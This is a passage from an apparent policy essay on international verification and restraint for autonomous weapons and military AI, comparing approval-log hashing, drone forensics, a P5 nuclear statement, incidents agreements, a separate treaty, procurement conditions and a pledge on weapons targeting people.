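2. Software converts each recording into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
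3. The control station immediately sends its code to the weapon, which stores it with the time. This is evidence that the two were in contact during the attack.
4. An international organisation regularly collects the codes, which reveal nothing useful about the fighting.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for some of the recordings, either at random or because it suspects a violation. It computes the codes again and checks that they match.

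A small number of checks could be enough to deter violations. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 drone attacks in a year and a machine chose the target in 20 of them. If inspectors pick 34 attacks at random and can always recognise a faked approval, they have about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. With only three checks, the chance is about 6 percent. In the repeated game described earlier, a 6 percent chance of detection was enough to deter a patient government, and a 50 percent chance was enough to deter an impatient one.

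However, inspectors would not always recognise a fake. A matching code proves that nobody changed the recording later, but an army could stage the recording or leave an attack out of the log. A drone whose radio link is jammed also can't exchange codes with the control station, and this is when armies most want autonomy. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study how states might cheat. He thinks the system would cost little compared with the weapons, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks.

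The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, offers a way to compare such schemes with earlier ones. It scores 31 arms control agreements on features such as how deep inspectors' access goes, how independent they are and whether checks begin automatically. Altmann's scheme would do well on independence, but its access is much shallower because inspectors would see records of attacks and not the software.

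Investigators can also examine a weapon after an attack without its owner's help. Kallenborn suggests that they look for reactions too fast for a person, or for more drones than the available operators could control. If the wreckage shows that a drone couldn't receive remote commands, it almost certainly operated by itself. Finding a chip designed for AI proves little, because a person may still have approved the target.

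Kallenborn also considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone isn't autonomous. That is too confident, because the Harpy finds radars without modern AI. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. This method works only after somebody has used the weapon, so it reveals much more about Russia's drones than about China's.

Baker's proposals concern large AI models that companies train on thousands of specialised chips. He thinks inspecting these chips could cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, if engineers first develop methods that protect secret data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that visits to data centres could often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

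Cryptography might eventually let an army prove which model it used without revealing the model, but the method is still slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which the proof for a single run of one language model took 803 seconds on one data-centre chip.

Checks on computing hardware are better suited to the large models that suggest targets in a headquarters than to the software on a small drone. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Even in a headquarters, knowing which model an army uses wouldn't show how carefully officers examine the model's advice.

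Baker's most useful lesson may be that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. Governments that already exchange policies and codes could add inspections later if they came to fear each other's weapons more.

### Six steps compared

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Step | Who must agree | Military cost | Ease of checking | Likely effect on states that don't take part |
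|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons | United States, Russia, China, France, United Kingdom | Very low | Very hard | Some pressure on other nuclear-armed states |
| Restraint on condition of reciprocity | One state to begin, its rivals to continue | Depends on the weapon | Hard before a weapon's use, easier afterwards | Large only if they also want to avoid the weapon |
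| Autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW | The states that join | Moderate, and higher near Russia | Partly possible with logs and investigations | Some on allies and suppliers, little on Russia |
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Two or more armed forces | Low | Fairly easy for visible behaviour | They may copy rules that work |
| Conditions on procurement and exports | Each buyer or seller | Low to moderate | Easy for the customer, hard for others | Strong on firms that need the market |
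| Help with testing and legal review | Donor and recipient | Very low | Easy to see the training, hard to see its effect | Small |

### A statement by the five nuclear-weapon states

The five already discuss nuclear issues in a forum called the "P5 process". Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the process has stalled but calls it a crucial route to modest measures on doctrine, new technologies and crisis communication. The five could agree on a statement there long before the next NPT review conference in 2031. They could start from the Biden–Xi wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 Russia said the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first, so the Western three could now invite Russia to begin those talks.

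Such a statement would require few concessions, partly because it would leave out the tasks for which the five are most likely to want AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison showing that American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss AI for early warning, command and targeting. A second step could be an agreement on human involvement in early-warning systems, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions as possible. Each country might promise, for example, that an officer will compare readings from two types of sensor before reporting an attack.

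Nobody outside could check this, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that a rival could tell whether a country was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. The statement would still give officials something to cite when a contractor or general proposes more automation. It might also influence Pakistan, which, unlike India, has not clearly accepted the principle, though it probably would not influence North Korea.

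### Conditional restraint and rules for encounters

Conditional restraint can start with a small step by one country. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a former American submarine officer, recommends that the United States declare how its uncrewed ships and aircraft will behave near other forces, while reserving the right to suspend these rules at any time. It would seek an agreement with China only after making this declaration.

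Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies that set rules for encounters at sea. The new agreement could specify how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship, which lights it must show and whom to call after a collision. Each navy could program its boats however it liked, since other navies would judge only what the boats did.

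Shugart's lists of what outsiders can and can't verify show the limits of this approach. Outsiders can see where an uncrewed vessel is, how fast it moves and how it is marked. They can't easily tell whether a person is steering it, or whether it would fire if another ship came too close. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments might promise that their autonomous systems will never fire first, which would help prevent an accidental battle. But a rival could confirm this only during a confrontation, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

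Rules like those in the 1972 agreement are meant for governments that want to avoid accidents. The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Such rules also would not have prevented a Russian aircraft from interfering with an American drone over the Black Sea and colliding with it in March 2023.

China may find this kind of agreement easier to accept than inspections. Shugart writes that China tends to think verification favours the stronger side, and that it wants trust to come before inspections. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI.

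Experts had done little work on the details until recently. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study the idea. The charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* quotes a participant in the resulting workshop who believed people had spent more hours that day on such measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before. A few more workshops and naval exercises would be cheap, and governments could hold them before negotiating anything.

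### A treaty outside the CCW

Wan and colleagues want governments to copy the talks on cluster munitions, in which participants shared a goal from the start, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaigners. Negotiators could start from the elements that the CCW experts agreed on in September 2026, which Human Rights Watch and its partners regard as a basis for a treaty. These elements are a compromise with Russia and the United States, so a separate conference could restore the stricter passages that the experts dropped.

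It isn't clear how many governments would follow. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules in November, while LB.ua puts the number at more than 100. LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a CCW protocol. But Russia could have vetoed that protocol. Ukraine is much less likely to join a treaty that limits its own drones but not Russia's, particularly after its experience with the landmine treaty.

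GIGA, a German research institute, argues that voluntary measures such as the Political Declaration are clearly insufficient without treaty duties and verification. A treaty among willing states could set up an organisation to collect approval codes, which no voluntary text has done. But its inspectors could visit only member states, so they might confirm that Austria and New Zealand are complying but learn nothing about the countries most likely to use the weapons.

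### Contracts, exports and help for other armies

A government buying a weapon can often see more of how it works than a treaty inspector can, because the seller doesn't regard its customer as an enemy. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a drone unless it keeps an approval log that operators cannot switch off, and could require new tests after each important software update. It could also require the supplier to tell all its customers when one of them finds a serious fault. The voluntary guidelines for industry that UNIDIR helped to launch in 2026 are partly meant to make responsible procurement easier.

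Exporters can attach conditions too. A company could deliver a drone that accepts only manufacturer-approved updates, which would make it harder for the buyer to remove the human approval step. But many buyers would worry that the seller could also disable the drone during a war. They might buy from Türkiye or China instead, or replace the software themselves.

Helping other countries with testing and legal review is the least controversial step. Few countries have engineers who can test target-recognition software, or military lawyers who can question those engineers. European governments could share test ranges, lend experts and publish an example review with the secret details removed. Horowitz and Scharre warn that better testing could also make a rival's weapons more effective. This risk is small if the help is mostly procedures and goes to partners such as Kenya, but it is a good reason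 not to share test data with everyone.

### A pledge on weapons that target people

Britain, France and Germany could pledge that for three years they will not field any weapon that selects and attacks people without a person approving each attack. They would still allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks, ships and missiles, and would continue research on all types of autonomous weapons. If no major military power fielded the prohibited weapons in that time, they would renew the pledge.

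The category is narrower than autonomous weapons in general, so the pledge would restrict the three governments less. They would still have to decide difficult cases. For example, a drone that attacks motorcycles in practice attacks their riders, so the governments should probably count it as targeting people. They might also want to exempt some defensive systems. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts that campaigns for robot arms control, opposes any autonomous attack on people but thinks that narrow, clearly defined exceptions would not make verification much harder.

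The three governments would also benefit if others followed. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get unless governments prohibit them. European soldiers and police could be among the victims.

The trigger for withdrawal needs more care than the promise itself. If any credible report were enough, Ukraine's 2025 claim that a Russian drone chose its own targets might have ended the pledge in its first week. A better trigger would have three conditions:

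- At least two independent kinds of evidence, such as wreckage and intercepted orders, show that a rival has fielded weapons of the prohibited type.
- The rival has used or deployed them repeatedly, so that a single malfunction doesn't count.
- The three governments have consulted each other and the accused state for 60 days, unless one of them is under attack.

They could then suspend the pledge only towards that rival and resume it if the rival stopped. Because the pledge has an exception for an attack, it might not survive a major war. In peacetime, it would still affect which weapons the three armies buy and how they train.

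One of the three might also be the accused. Suppose a French drone kills two armed men at a checkpoint abroad, and Russia says the drone chose them without human approval. France should immediately preserve its recordings and confirm that it carried out the attack. Altmann suggests that, even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes of such recordings. If Switzerland had that role, it could compare the codes and confirm within days that France had not altered them or the recordings. Swiss experts could then watch the video under an agreement to keep its details secret.

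If the video shows an officer examining the men and approving the attack, the accusation is false, although the attack may still have been unlawful. If it shows no approval, France has to explain whether the drone malfunctioned or the army broke its promise. If the recording is missing, nobody can settle the matter, and the other signatories should treat repeated gaps as a warning. Russia might reject the Swiss finding regardless, but Germany and Britain would know whether to keep trusting France.

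A false accusation against Russia would be harder to resolve, because Russia would not have stored any codes and would probably refuse to share its recordings. The governments might find an AI chip in a wreck and draw the wrong conclusion. Requiring two kinds of evidence reduces that risk but allows some real violations to go unanswered.

Governments may also be reluctant to accuse each other formally. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a member demand an inspection of another member it suspects of breaking the treaty, but no member has ever done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

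Russia probably wouldn't match this pledge while fighting in Ukraine, since drones that target infantry are valuable there. China might endorse it in words, as it did with its ban on "unacceptable" weapons. The pledge would more likely influence other European armies and their suppliers. Its first three years would also show whether approval logs work.

### What if a rival cheats?

Opponents of restraint have good reason to worry about a war that begins before anyone discovers the cheating. Suppose Russia accepted the pledge but secretly prepared an update that removed the approval step from 100,000 drones, then installed it on the first night of an invasion. Investigators might prove the violation two months later, when Russian troops already held the ground. No outside authority could force Russia to comply, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally have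 to enforce arms control by responding in kind.

Horowitz and Scharre think democracies could be particularly exposed, because they are more likely to keep agreements. Shugart expects American and Chinese forces to disrupt each other's communications in a war, and thinks the pressure of large-scale combat would probably make both sides abandon any limits on autonomy. If he is right, an army that had obeyed such limits would enter the war with less experience and perhaps less reliable software.

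The main reply is that the honest side can also update its software quickly. A country that scraps its missiles may need years to rebuild them, but an army that continued its research could respond to cheating within days or weeks. In the first version of the earlier game, a state got 0 if it held back while its rival developed the weapon, and restraint made sense only if the state put the probability p that its rival would also hold back above two-thirds. If a quick response raises that 0 to 1.5, the expected payoff from restraint is 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is greater than the 2 + p from developing the weapon when p is above one-third.

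However, a rival that knows the update is ready has less reason to feel reassured. A quick response also makes no difference in the second version of the game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the state prefers to develop the weapon whatever its rival does. Commanders who believe they will lose without autonomous drones will not hold back, even if they have a fallback plan.

The objection is therefore convincing against a promise to give up drones that can attack tanks after losing their radio link. It is weaker against a pledge limited to weapons that target people, especially if current software often mistakes farmers for soldiers. It hardly applies to rules for encounters at sea or to human control of nuclear weapons, because a country that cheated would also endanger itself.

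### What can others do without Washington?

European governments and other middle powers, such as Brazil, Japan and South Korea, would lose a lot of influence if they acted without the United States. China bases its military plans on what American forces do, so a European promise would not reassure it much. European armies also depend on American technology, such as the Maven software that NATO bought.

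But waiting also carries risks. American policy on landmines and military AI has changed with each president, so an agreement that needs American leadership can collapse after an election. If other governments were already using a set of rules, a later administration could join them. Drones that strike independently are not yet widely used, according to activists cited by CNA, and a limit is easier to accept before an army relies on the weapon.

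Britain and France could start by publishing a joint policy on how people check AI-assisted nuclear warnings, as the General Assembly urged in 2025. They could also vote for the General Assembly's next resolution on the subject and explain how they interpret it. Neither step would require them to give up a weapon or get American consent, but they would have to consider how each affects their nuclear cooperation with the United States.

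EU members have more influence as buyers. The EU's defence fund already excludes some autonomous weapons, and governments could go further by requiring approval logs in the drones they buy with joint funds. American companies that wanted those contracts would have to comply, whatever the Pentagon's policy. Poland and the Baltic states may object if the requirement delays drones they need now, so it should start with new models.

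A mixed group of countries could also test verification methods on each other. In the UK–Norway Initiative, a country with nuclear weapons and one without practised checking the dismantling of a warhead while protecting secret information. Britain, Norway, Japan and Brazil could run a similar exercise for drones by trying to forge each other's approval logs. If a forgery succeeded, they would know before a treaty depended on the logs.

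Governments that want a treaty could keep working in the CCW while announcing that they will start their own negotiations in 2029 if the CCW group doesn't recommend a binding protocol by the end of its mandate. Until then they could prepare a draft. This would put some pressure on Russia and the United States, which have more influence in the CCW than they would have over talks they weren't part of.

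Like the cluster munitions convention, a separate treaty would probably have to let members fight alongside non-members such as the United States. This exception would weaken the treaty, because a European army could benefit from American weapons that it had promised not to use itself. The treaty could still forbid members to operate those weapons, buy them or request their use in a particular attack.
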